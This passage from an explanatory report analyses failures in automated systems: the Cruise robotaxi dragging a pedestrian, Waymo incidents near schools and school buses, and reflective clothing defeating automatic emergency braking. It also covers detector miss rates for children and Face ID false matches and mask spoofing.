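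The robotaxi also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed for the pedestrian's safety. The second half of that rule gives Cruise a possible defense, since the prediction was correct until the Nissan hit her. But the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

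After the Nissan hit her, Cruise's software lost track of her intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software braked because something it could not identify was in the road ahead and might be a person, whereas Uber's had ignored unidentified objects unless they were directly in the car's path. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before the impact, which slowed the car by only half a mile per hour.

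### Whether anyone could have stopped in time

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. The woman had just landed 21.5 feet ahead at that point, so the robotaxi would have had to respond instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. Software that braked for a collision in the next lane would have had about two seconds to issue the command. Exponent nonetheless concludes in its summary that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, which seems inconsistent with the 0.78-second figure.

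Exponent also asked whether a human driver would have done better. It used a *human-reference model*, which estimates when a specified driver would notice the hazard and how long they would take to respond, then calculates the result from the physics of braking. Exponent took its response times from published studies, including some on unexpected hazards at night.

| What the driver responds to | Time before impact (s) | Response time (s) | Braking time (s) | Total needed (s) |
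|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan hits the pedestrian | 2.9 | 2.0–3.0 | 1.1–1.2 | 3.1–4.2 |
| Pedestrian comes off the Nissan | 1.17 | 2.0–3.0 | 1.1–1.2 | 3.1–4.2 |
| Pedestrian lands in the lane | 0.78 | 1.1–1.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 2.2–2.8 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her in all three cases. This is clearly right for the second and third, but the comparison in the first case is too pessimistic because, like the NTSB's estimate for the Tempe operator, it adds up seconds as though the car kept its full speed while braking. The robotaxi covered about 23 m in those 2.9 seconds. A driver going 17.6 mph who took 2.0 seconds to respond would travel about 16 m before braking and another 5 or 6 m while stopping. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range would therefore have stopped just short of her if they saw the first collision and braked for it. Exponent notes that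 some would not have, because glare or the windshield pillar blocked their view or because they did not expect the collision.

### Why the car pulled over

The first impact injured the woman badly, but even a better driver might not have avoided it. The car's movement after that impact is stronger evidence against the design. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

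According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software determined the car's response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

Pulling over makes sense when another car has scraped the robotaxi's side, for example, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. City officials had complained repeatedly about Cruise cars obstructing streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, which means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

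After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the same manoeuvre can crush or drag the person. Cruise's protocol accounted for this, and a frontal impact in these circumstances would have triggered an emergency stop. The car misjudged where the impact was. Its uncertainty about what it had hit did not matter here, because the software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as if it were a person.

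The collision software located an impact by looking up the object's last tracked position. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The resulting track placed her at the side of the car. The software recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

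Another check, of whether the car was already in an acceptable place, could have kept it still. The car was in the outermost lane and had no lane further out to move into. But Cruise's digital map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not recognize that the car's position was acceptable. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

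The car reached 7.7 mph. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in a left-side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the front left wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, a check for mechanical trouble detected that the rear left wheel was rotating differently from the others. The software determined that the car was no longer driving properly, and the car stopped three seconds later, ending the dragging. Otherwise, it might have gone up to 100 feet.

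Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Every component worked roughly as designed. The weakness was that the car acted on a single best guess about the collision when its sensors were least able to support one. If, for illustration, dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for ten minutes, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above about 1 in 1,000, even if a side impact is by far the most likely explanation. The chance is well above that when a car has just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then hit something.

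Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. A delay of a few seconds is minor compared with the harm it could have prevented.

### Was it an insane hypothetical?

Cruise staff called the demand that their software keep track of a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". They had a point about the details, because a sensible hazard list would not include a pedestrian going over the roof of a Nissan and landing in the next lane.

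The broader category, in which a person may be under the car after a collision, is much easier to think of. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting anyone until someone has checked covers the Nissan case, a fall from a bicycle, and many other accidents that nobody has described yet. The dragging therefore seems to have been foreseeable but omitted, even if the events that led to it were close to unforeseeable.

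After three weeks of searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles at the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision by then would have been 39% if the true rate were one per 10 million miles, and 5% if it were one per 100 million. The higher rate fits better, though a single event is weak evidence. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks.

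Cruise changed the collision software and reported that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, this was a test on the one case the engineers had studied most closely.

Cruise did not operate long enough to provide a better test. On 3 October 2023 it met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video that showed its car dragging a pedestrian. Cruise did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably kept several of the regulators from seeing the video properly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. *ODI Resume* (2025), from the Office of Defects Investigation at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, closed the federal investigation in January 2025. Cruise had ceased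 operating by then.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since had an incident that began similarly. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) cites police as saying that a car in Dallas hit a man late on 7 August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and that he died.

The space under a car also remains a problem. In late 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat that had been sitting beneath it for several seconds. A woman was crouching beside the car at the time, trying to coax the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Critics said a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong.

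### A child outside a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street.

The pedestrian had been in the last of five vehicles queuing at the intersection. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that video reviewed by the NTSB showed her getting out of the right rear door and running across the road between her vehicle and the one ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

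Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that she emerged suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the software detected her as soon as she began to appear and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

This is another human-reference model, and the physics of braking shows how much its result depends on reaction time. A car that starts at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant deceleration a over a distance d hits an obstacle at speed v, where

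v² = v₀² − 2ad

If the car braked at 0.8 g, a hard stop on dry road, it needed about 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph at the same rate takes about 1.2 m, so the simulated human began to brake about 2 m later, which at 17 mph is a little over a quarter of a second.

A computer could plausibly beat an attentive person by that much. The claim may even understate the computer's advantage, since many drivers outside a school are not fully attentive. But peer review of the model does not cover Waymo's result for this crash, which depends on the company's own reconstruction of when the girl became visible.

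A more serious limitation is the starting speed. "In this same situation" suggests that the simulated human was also driving at 17 mph, but the main dispute is whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation five days after the crash, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to posted speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. The NTSB's account gives a figure of 25 mph for the location, so 17 mph may well have been legal, though it could still have been too fast with so many children nearby.

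By the same equation, if the car had braked over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed up to √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. So going about one mile per hour slower could have prevented the collision. This rough result assumes that she ran the same way and that the brakes worked equally well, but it does not depend on the value chosen for a. Even the slower-reacting human in Waymo's model would have stopped in time from about 10 mph. The car may therefore have been going too fast, even if Waymo may be right that it reacted faster than a person would have.

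This case was foreseeable, because children run out from behind parked cars near schools at half past eight in the morning, and the car had been in front of the school moments earlier. If Waymo decided that 17 mph was an acceptable speed there, the collision came from a risk it knew about and accepted. If the software had no rule for slowing down in such a scene, a requirement was missing.

The response after the impact was better than in San Francisco. The car stayed in its lane, and a remote worker in Michigan called 911 before directing the car to the curb. In the San Francisco case, Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had ever contacted emergency services. The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026, and its investigation was still open when Land Line reported on them a week later. NHTSA's inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the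 agency decides whether a suspected defect needs a fuller investigation.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out to pick up or drop off children. Learner drivers know this rule, and Waymo's engineers surely did too.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after footage showed a Waymo in Atlanta illegally passing a school bus that was unloading children. According to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, the car came from the right side of the bus, crossed in front of it, and turned left around it. In Austin, the school district reported several more violations that autumn and winter.

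Waymo responded with a software update, which it said it had fully deployed by 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*. Waymo filed a formal recall in December. In a software recall, the company installs the update and files a report with NHTSA, and no one has to bring in a car.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, at 7:55 on a clear morning, a Waymo in Austin came to a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote worker the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus illegally during that stop.

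On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. According to The Machine Record, NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after the date of the fix.

The fix could still have reduced violations, since the period after it was longer. If the count starts with the school year in August 2025, it covers about three months of school before the fix and perhaps eight or nine after it. At an unchanged violation rate, about three quarters of the incidents would come after the fix. If the fix halved the rate, nearly 60% would. Changes in fleet size and in how closely people were watching would shift these figures. But if the fix had prevented nearly all violations, it is very unlikely that most incidents would have come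 after it, unless driving had increased enormously.

Although the situation was well defined, it probably stayed hard partly because a small detail changes how a car should respond to a stopped bus. A robotaxi that waited behind every stopped bus or delivery truck would block the street, so the software has to pass most of them. When a school bus has its lights on and its stop arm out, however, the car has to stop, as it does when a construction worker holds up a stop sign. These signals can also be hard to see from some directions. In Austin the stop arms were on the driver's side of the bus, while the car in Atlanta approached from the other side.

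The January incident shows that better detection might not be enough. The software stopped the car and sent the right question to a remote worker, but this fallback failed when the worker's mistaken answer released the car. A stricter design could have kept the car stopped as long as its own cameras detected flashing red lights, whatever the worker answered. Waymo's cars would then have waited needlessly behind buses more often, which is a real but small drawback.

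The number of encounters also makes this harder. If each of the 2,895 cars met one loading school bus per school day and handled 99.9% of these encounters correctly, the fleet would still break the law about three times per school day.

By the time of the Austin violation, Waymo had a rule for stopped school buses, had seen the rule fail, and had issued an update, so this input could hardly be called unanticipated.

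### When the traffic lights went out

Thubron reports that when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, clusters of Waymos sat motionless at intersections. The software treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This is standard procedure when signals fail, so the designers had clearly considered dark traffic lights.

A rule that works for one car at one dark intersection may not work for a whole fleet. At a crowded four-way stop, drivers take turns by making eye contact, edging forward and giving way. A cautious car can wait a long time for its turn, holding up a second robotaxi behind it. If the cars needed human help, they would also all need it at once. A few remote workers can handle occasional questions from a large fleet, but not several hundred questions in the same ten minutes.

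Ordinary tests would probably miss this problem. The guarantee behind a held-out test assumes that the test items are independent draws. The motorcycle on a rack in the toll-gate example fools the camera only once in a while, but a power cut can put most of a fleet into the same rare situation at once. Even a million recorded encounters with single dark signals would reveal little about what happens then.

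### What crash rates can show

Companies usually answer stories like these with statistics, and reasonably so, because a handful of incidents cannot show whether robotaxis are more or less dangerous than human drivers. Cruise pointed out in its summary of the two reports that more than 40,000 people die on US roads each year. But a fair comparison needs a rate per mile and a suitable group of human drivers, and both are hard to establish for collisions with pedestrians.

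The first difficulty is that serious crashes are rare. Cruise counted no pedestrian injuries in more than 5 million miles before the October 2023 crash, which became the first. By the usual Poisson calculation, one event in 5 million miles is compatible with a true rate from about one per million miles to one per 200 million. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. In all five, the car tried to avoid the collision but could not. NHTSA does not give a mileage for these collisions, and its count and Cruise's may cover different kinds of driving.

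Death rates take even longer to measure. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths a year come to about one per 75 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers, a company would need about 225 million miles without a death. Pedestrians are only a fraction of those who die, so a separate result for them would take several times as many miles. If the company updates the software during that time, a somewhat different system will have driven the early miles.

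The second difficulty is choosing what to compare. Waymo publishes charts that compare crashes of its cars with no human driver on board to human benchmarks, by type of crash and regardless of fault. Ignoring fault is sensible because it prevents a company from explaining away its own crashes. But in 43% of the collisions that Waymo reported under a federal order, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. Waymo says that nobody can yet estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty. Human drivers often don't report minor scrapes, so comparing all of Waymo's collisions with only the reported human ones would make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

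That severity measure leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and would make little sense for them. When a car weighing more than two tonnes hits a nine-year-old at 6 mph, the car's speed changes by less than a tenth of a mile per hour. Both the Santa Monica collision and a much worse one would therefore count as trivial by that measure.

The choice of human drivers to compare with robotaxis matters as much as the choice of measure. A national average is the wrong comparison because robotaxis drive only in particular cities, on streets their companies have selected and mapped. Even human drivers in the same city may use different roads at different times of day. A benchmark that includes drunk and distracted drivers shows whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, while Waymo's model of an attentive driver sets a higher standard. Koopman complains that Exponent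 switched between such standards, comparing the Cruise car with a highly capable robot at one point and an ordinary human driver at another.

Near misses provide evidence much sooner than crashes do. In the Cruise investigation, NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, more than 200 for every collision. Traffic violations can also provide early evidence. Waymo's recall filing on school buses reported no collisions, so the violations it described do not affect the company's crash rate.

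## Pedestrians in reflective clothing and automatic braking

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, the function that Uber disabled in its Volvo. Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025) cites earlier research in which systems that detect pedestrians cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%. That research found no benefit on unlit roads at night, where pedestrians are most likely to die.

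People who walk or work near traffic after dark often wear retroreflective material, which reflects headlights back towards the car and so looks bright to the driver. Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested whether wearing it also helps automatic braking.

The researchers tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or far side. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. The crosswalk was either unlit (0 lux) or lit by light towers to 10 or 20 lux. The Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs that tested high beams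 with the mannequin in black clothes.

The team tested each condition up to three times, stopping sooner if a car clearly responded or clearly did not. The car hit the mannequin in 99 of the 167 runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists the average speed reductions below, each based on roughly four runs. Kidd and Spivey give collisions by car, not by outfit, but a reduction of 0% means the car hit the mannequin at full speed every time.

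| Car (collisions/runs) | Crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V (46/55) | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% | – |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 (52/59) | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% | – |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% | – |
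| Subaru Forester (1/53) | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | – |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

The comparison is clearest for the Mazda, which at 20 lux lost 84% of its speed on average when the mannequin wore black, and none when the same clothes had reflective strips. Without street lighting, the Honda did not slow for any outfit on low beams, so those runs can't be used to compare clothing. With street lighting, it slowed for black clothes and for white clothes, but never for either reflective outfit.

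### Why strips might hide a person

Strips on the joints help human drivers because people recognise the way a walking body moves, even from a few bright points. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have registered the strips as separate segments and missed the human form. A detector trained on images learns whatever features set people apart in those images, and a connected outline is probably one of them. If the strips are much brighter than the black fabric between them, the camera may record little more than short bars against a dark road.

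The Mazda's results fit this explanation well. Without street lighting and at 10 lux, it slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothes, so reflective material alone did not prevent it from slowing. The Honda's results are harder to interpret. The jacket lights up the trunk and arms as one shape, yet the Honda never slowed for it. Perhaps its detector also needed the legs to be visible, and they stayed dark. Glare could also have upset the camera's exposure, or the software could have learned that objects shining brightly in headlights are usually signs, posts and barriers, which a car should not brake for.

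Testing these explanations would require other outfits. Plain white strips on black clothing would break up the outline without causing glare, while a full reflective suit would cause glare but leave the outline intact. When a reporter asked Kidd why the two models struggled, he could not explain it (Streetsblog USA, *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People*, 2025).

Radar did not solve the problem either. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two that never slowed for the strips had radar. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so the strips should have made little difference to its signal. The software may have braked only when the camera confirmed a person, which would be a reasonable way to avoid false alarms.

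The experiment shows that this weakness exists, but not how common it is. Even if the three models were a random sample, two failures out of three would be consistent with anywhere from about 9% to 99% of all models having the problem. Kidd and Spivey also used only one mannequin and one speed, and they ran no statistical tests because the sample was small. The Forester shows that a production system can work with reflective clothing, although the results do not identify what made it better.

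### Newer cars and real work clothes

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might keep the wearer's outline whole. Kidd and Spivey left that question to future research. The American Automobile Association examined it in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using a fluorescent shirt and pants with reflective strips that met ANSI Class 3, the highest American standard for such clothing.

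AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing its path, five times per outfit by day and five times at night. At night, the cars used low beams and there was no street lighting.

| Car, at night | Standard clothing: braked | Standard clothing: avoided dummy | High-visibility clothing: braked | High-visibility clothing: avoided dummy |
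|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Overall, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs when it wore standard clothing and 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothing. The Accord stopped responding altogether to the dummy in high-visibility clothing, but the totals alone would suggest that the clothing was harmless.

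The Accord's result could be due to chance. It braked in three of its ten night runs, all with the dummy in standard clothing. If clothing made no difference, the probability that all three would fall among the five standard-clothing runs is 1 in 12. The CR-V's similar failures make chance less likely. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, regardless of clothing, which suggests that the problem is how the clothing looks in headlights at night, not its colour or cut.

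Night performance has improved since 2019, when AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models and none braked in any of 16 night runs. Some of the improvement may depend on the driver, because AAA's test drivers lifted off the accelerator after a warning. In the Model 3, this alone slowed the car considerably before emergency braking began.

### How a standard dummy leaves the weakness unseen

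Reflective clothing was easy to foresee, since anyone listing what pedestrians wear at night would soon think of a road worker's vest. People wear reflective strips so that drivers will see them, unlike the trucker at the toll gate, who chose his tarpaulin to deceive a camera. Vests may have been missing from the training data, as in Koopman's example, but the test results do not show what data the manufacturers used. Without records of what Honda and Mazda knew, "foreseeable but omitted" seems the best description.

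IIHS had given the CR-V an "advanced" rating, its second-highest grade, for avoiding pedestrians at night, and the Forester a "superior" one. It had not rated the CX-5 at night. The dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue pants. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* also lists the 2022 Accord as "advanced", though AAA tested a later model.

It makes sense to standardise the dummy, because laboratories need comparable results and the dummy has to resemble a person to radar as well as to cameras. But repeated runs with the same dummy measure only how reliably a car responds to that dummy, because they don't sample the clothes people wear. Manufacturers also know the dummy's specification in advance and can tune their systems to it. Kidd and Spivey warn that such requirements may encourage designs too narrow for real roads. Volvo's simulation of the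 Tempe crash could not have revealed this kind of weakness either, because it assumed ideal sensors.

Kidd told Streetsblog USA that pedestrians should keep wearing the strips for now. Automatic braking is only a backup for the driver, and IIHS found that it had a negligible effect on crashes on dark roads, so pedestrians lose little protection when the strips interfere with it. That loss grows as automatic braking improves at night.

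### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Photographs of real streets include far more variety than a dummy does. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published detectors, four that recognise many kinds of object and four specialised for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two people labelled the age group and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Skin-tone labels already existed for BDD100k, the only US dataset.

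A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Li and colleagues counted a person as missed if no box overlapped the correct box by more than 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives miss rates averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | People labelled | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
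| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 8,805 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 7,265 | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The miss rate is about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and all eight detectors missed children more often. Relative to the adult miss rate, the gap is largest for some of the most accurate detectors. Cascade RCNN, for example, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. The night figure for children is less certain because EuroCity-Night, the only dataset taken entirely at night, includes just 68 children.

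Li and colleagues think size may be the reason, since children occupy fewer pixels and small objects are harder to detect. If a detector needs a person to reach a certain height in the image, a car has to be about 30% closer to detect a child of 1.2 m than an adult of 1.75 m. But the detectors may also have been trained on too few children. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer adults and found nearly the same gap, so the mix of people in the test did not cause it, but a shortage of children in training still could have. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall would help separate the two causes.

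Low light raised the miss rate for every group. It also created a gap of about 3 points between women's and men's miss rates that did not exist in daylight.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, but all four general detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test of another detector, DETR, on 1,000 photographs for each skin tone from the FACET dataset. DETR tended to find people with lighter skin more often, but its confidence in its detections did not differ significantly. The results may disagree because the detectors, images and measures were different.

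The comparison does not include wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left out disability because labellers cannot consistently identify it in images from vehicles. That is true of many disabilities, but a wheelchair is usually visible. The bigger problem is probably that too few wheelchair users appear in the images, since even children made up only 3% of the people labelled for age. Measuring a useful miss rate for wheelchair users would require deliberately collecting images of them.

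These miss rates do not translate directly into crashes. The detectors are research models, and each result comes from a single image, while a car receives many images a second and may also have radar. The researchers also did not label clothing, so a worker in reflective strips whom every detector missed would be counted only as a missed adult.

### Responses from carmakers and testers

In January 2025, Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the IIHS results to improve its systems, particularly at night. Honda promised that month to analyse what it called IIHS's "non-standard" testing. AAA's later test does not show whether Honda changed anything, because it used a 2024 Accord.

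Kidd and Spivey asked testing organisations to consider varying the mannequin's clothes, and AAA made a similar request to regulators that October. The main American rule, adopted in May 2024, predates both requests. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024), it requires pedestrian braking on all new light vehicles, and the amendments made that November concerned warning signals, an error in one pedestrian scenario and some superfluous wording. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, according to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which makes test dummies.

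Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, varies its tests more. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* adds a "robustness layer" of more complicated conditions meant to encourage reliable performance on real roads. For frontal collisions, the headings in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) are speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. None covers clothing. A reflective outfit would be easy to add. Under Kidd and Spivey's stopping rule, two runs would be enough to identify a car that never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

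## Masks presented to Apple's Face ID

Reflective strips interfere with automatic braking by accident, but someone who holds a mask up to another person's phone is trying to cause an error. A mask here means an imitation of someone's face, made to pass as that person. Showing a face-recognition sensor such a mask, or a photograph, in order to be accepted as someone else is called a *presentation attack*, or spoofing.

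Apple introduced Face ID with the iPhone X, which went on sale on 3 November 2017. Owners can use Face ID instead of a passcode to unlock the phone, approve payments and sign in to apps. A week after the launch, a security firm in Hanoi announced that it had unlocked an iPhone X with a mask.

### How Face ID decides whether to unlock

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), a white paper from the month of the launch, describes how Face ID unlocks a phone. When the owner lifts the phone or taps the screen, the camera tries to detect a face. The software then checks for attention, meaning open eyes directed at the phone. This makes it harder to unlock a phone by holding it in front of its sleeping owner.

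Next, a projector casts more than 30,000 dots of infrared light onto the face, and an infrared camera records where they land. Because the projector and the camera sit slightly apart, a dot on the tip of the nose appears shifted compared with a dot on the cheek behind it. The software uses these shifts to calculate a *depth map*, which records how far away each part of the face is. The camera also takes flat infrared images. To guard against spoofing, the phone captures several depth maps and flat images in a random order and projects a dot pattern specific to the device.

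A neural network converts these captures into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Apple developed its matching networks using more than a billion images. Such training aims to produce similar lists for captures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. The phone counts the face as a match if the new template is similar enough to the one it stored at enrolment, when the owner first showed it their face in several poses.

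Face ID can update its stored data as a user's face changes. After a successful match, it may keep the new template for a limited number of later unlocks. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the stored data. This feature later became the main reason people doubted the mask demonstration.

A separate network handles presentation attack detection, the task of distinguishing a live person from an artefact in front of the sensor. Apple says it trained this network to resist photos and masks. If Face ID can't confirm the owner, the user can enter the passcode instead. The phone requires the passcode after five failed matches, after a restart, and after 48 hours without an unlock.

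### What "one in a million" measures

Apple said a random person had about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of unlocking someone else's iPhone X with Face ID, compared with 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint sensor. This is a false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

The 1-in-a-million figure helps estimate the risk that a stranger could unlock a lost phone. If five strangers each try once before the phone requires the passcode, the chance that one gets in is about 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the chance for each stranger can rise to 1 in 500,000 if the owner enrols a second appearance, because the stranger's face could match either one.

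Measuring a false-match rate this low takes many comparisons but far fewer people. If about 3 million independent comparisons produce no false match, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in a million. A group of 2,450 people contains that many pairs, but pairs that share a person are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker than from 3 million independent comparisons. Apple does not explain in its white paper how it arrived at its figure.

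Twins are the simplest example of what the figure leaves out. Suppose an owner's identical twin can unlock the phone with their face every time. Face ID then gives no protection against the twin, but the twin is one of about 340 million Americans, so the chance that a random American can unlock the phone rises only from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 997,000.

Apple acknowledged this exception at the launch event, where its marketing chief, Phil Schiller, said the odds were worse for close genetic relatives (Fortune, 2017). The white paper says the probability is "different" for twins, for siblings who look like the owner, and among children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Apple's current documentation says it is "higher".

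Users soon found examples. NPR (2017) reports that the Wall Street Journal fooled Face ID with eight-year-old identical triplets, who fall under two of the exceptions. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) describes videos of brothers unlocking the same phone.

In another family, a ten-year-old boy picked up his mother's new iPhone X and unlocked it with a glance. The error was a false match. *Mom's iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old's Face* (Korosec, 2017) reports that his father concluded the anti-spoofing network had not worked as intended, but that network is designed to detect artefacts, and the boy's face was real. *Apple's Face ID security fooled by simple face mask* (Sophos News, 2017) reports that the boy could still sometimes unlock the phone after his mother enrolled her face again. Children and siblings have far more opportunities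 to pick up a phone than strangers do, so the people who try to unlock one are not a random sample of the population.

A mask is further still from a random person. Leaving the attention check aside, and assuming that a face has to pass both networks, the chance of an unlock is

P(unlock) = P(match) · P(accepted as live | match)

A stranger has a live face, so the second factor is close to 1 and nearly all the protection comes from the first, which is one in a million. A mask maker copies the owner's face to bring the first factor as close to 1 as possible. The protection then depends mainly on the second factor, for which the white paper gives no figure. Any figure would hold only for the kinds of mask Apple had tested.

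### Bkav's two masks

The Hanoi firm was Bkav, which sells security software and makes smartphones. On 10 November 2017, it released a video in which an employee uncovers a mask in front of an iPhone X and the phone unlocks. The mask combined printed and handmade parts, and Bkav (2017) put its cost at about $150.

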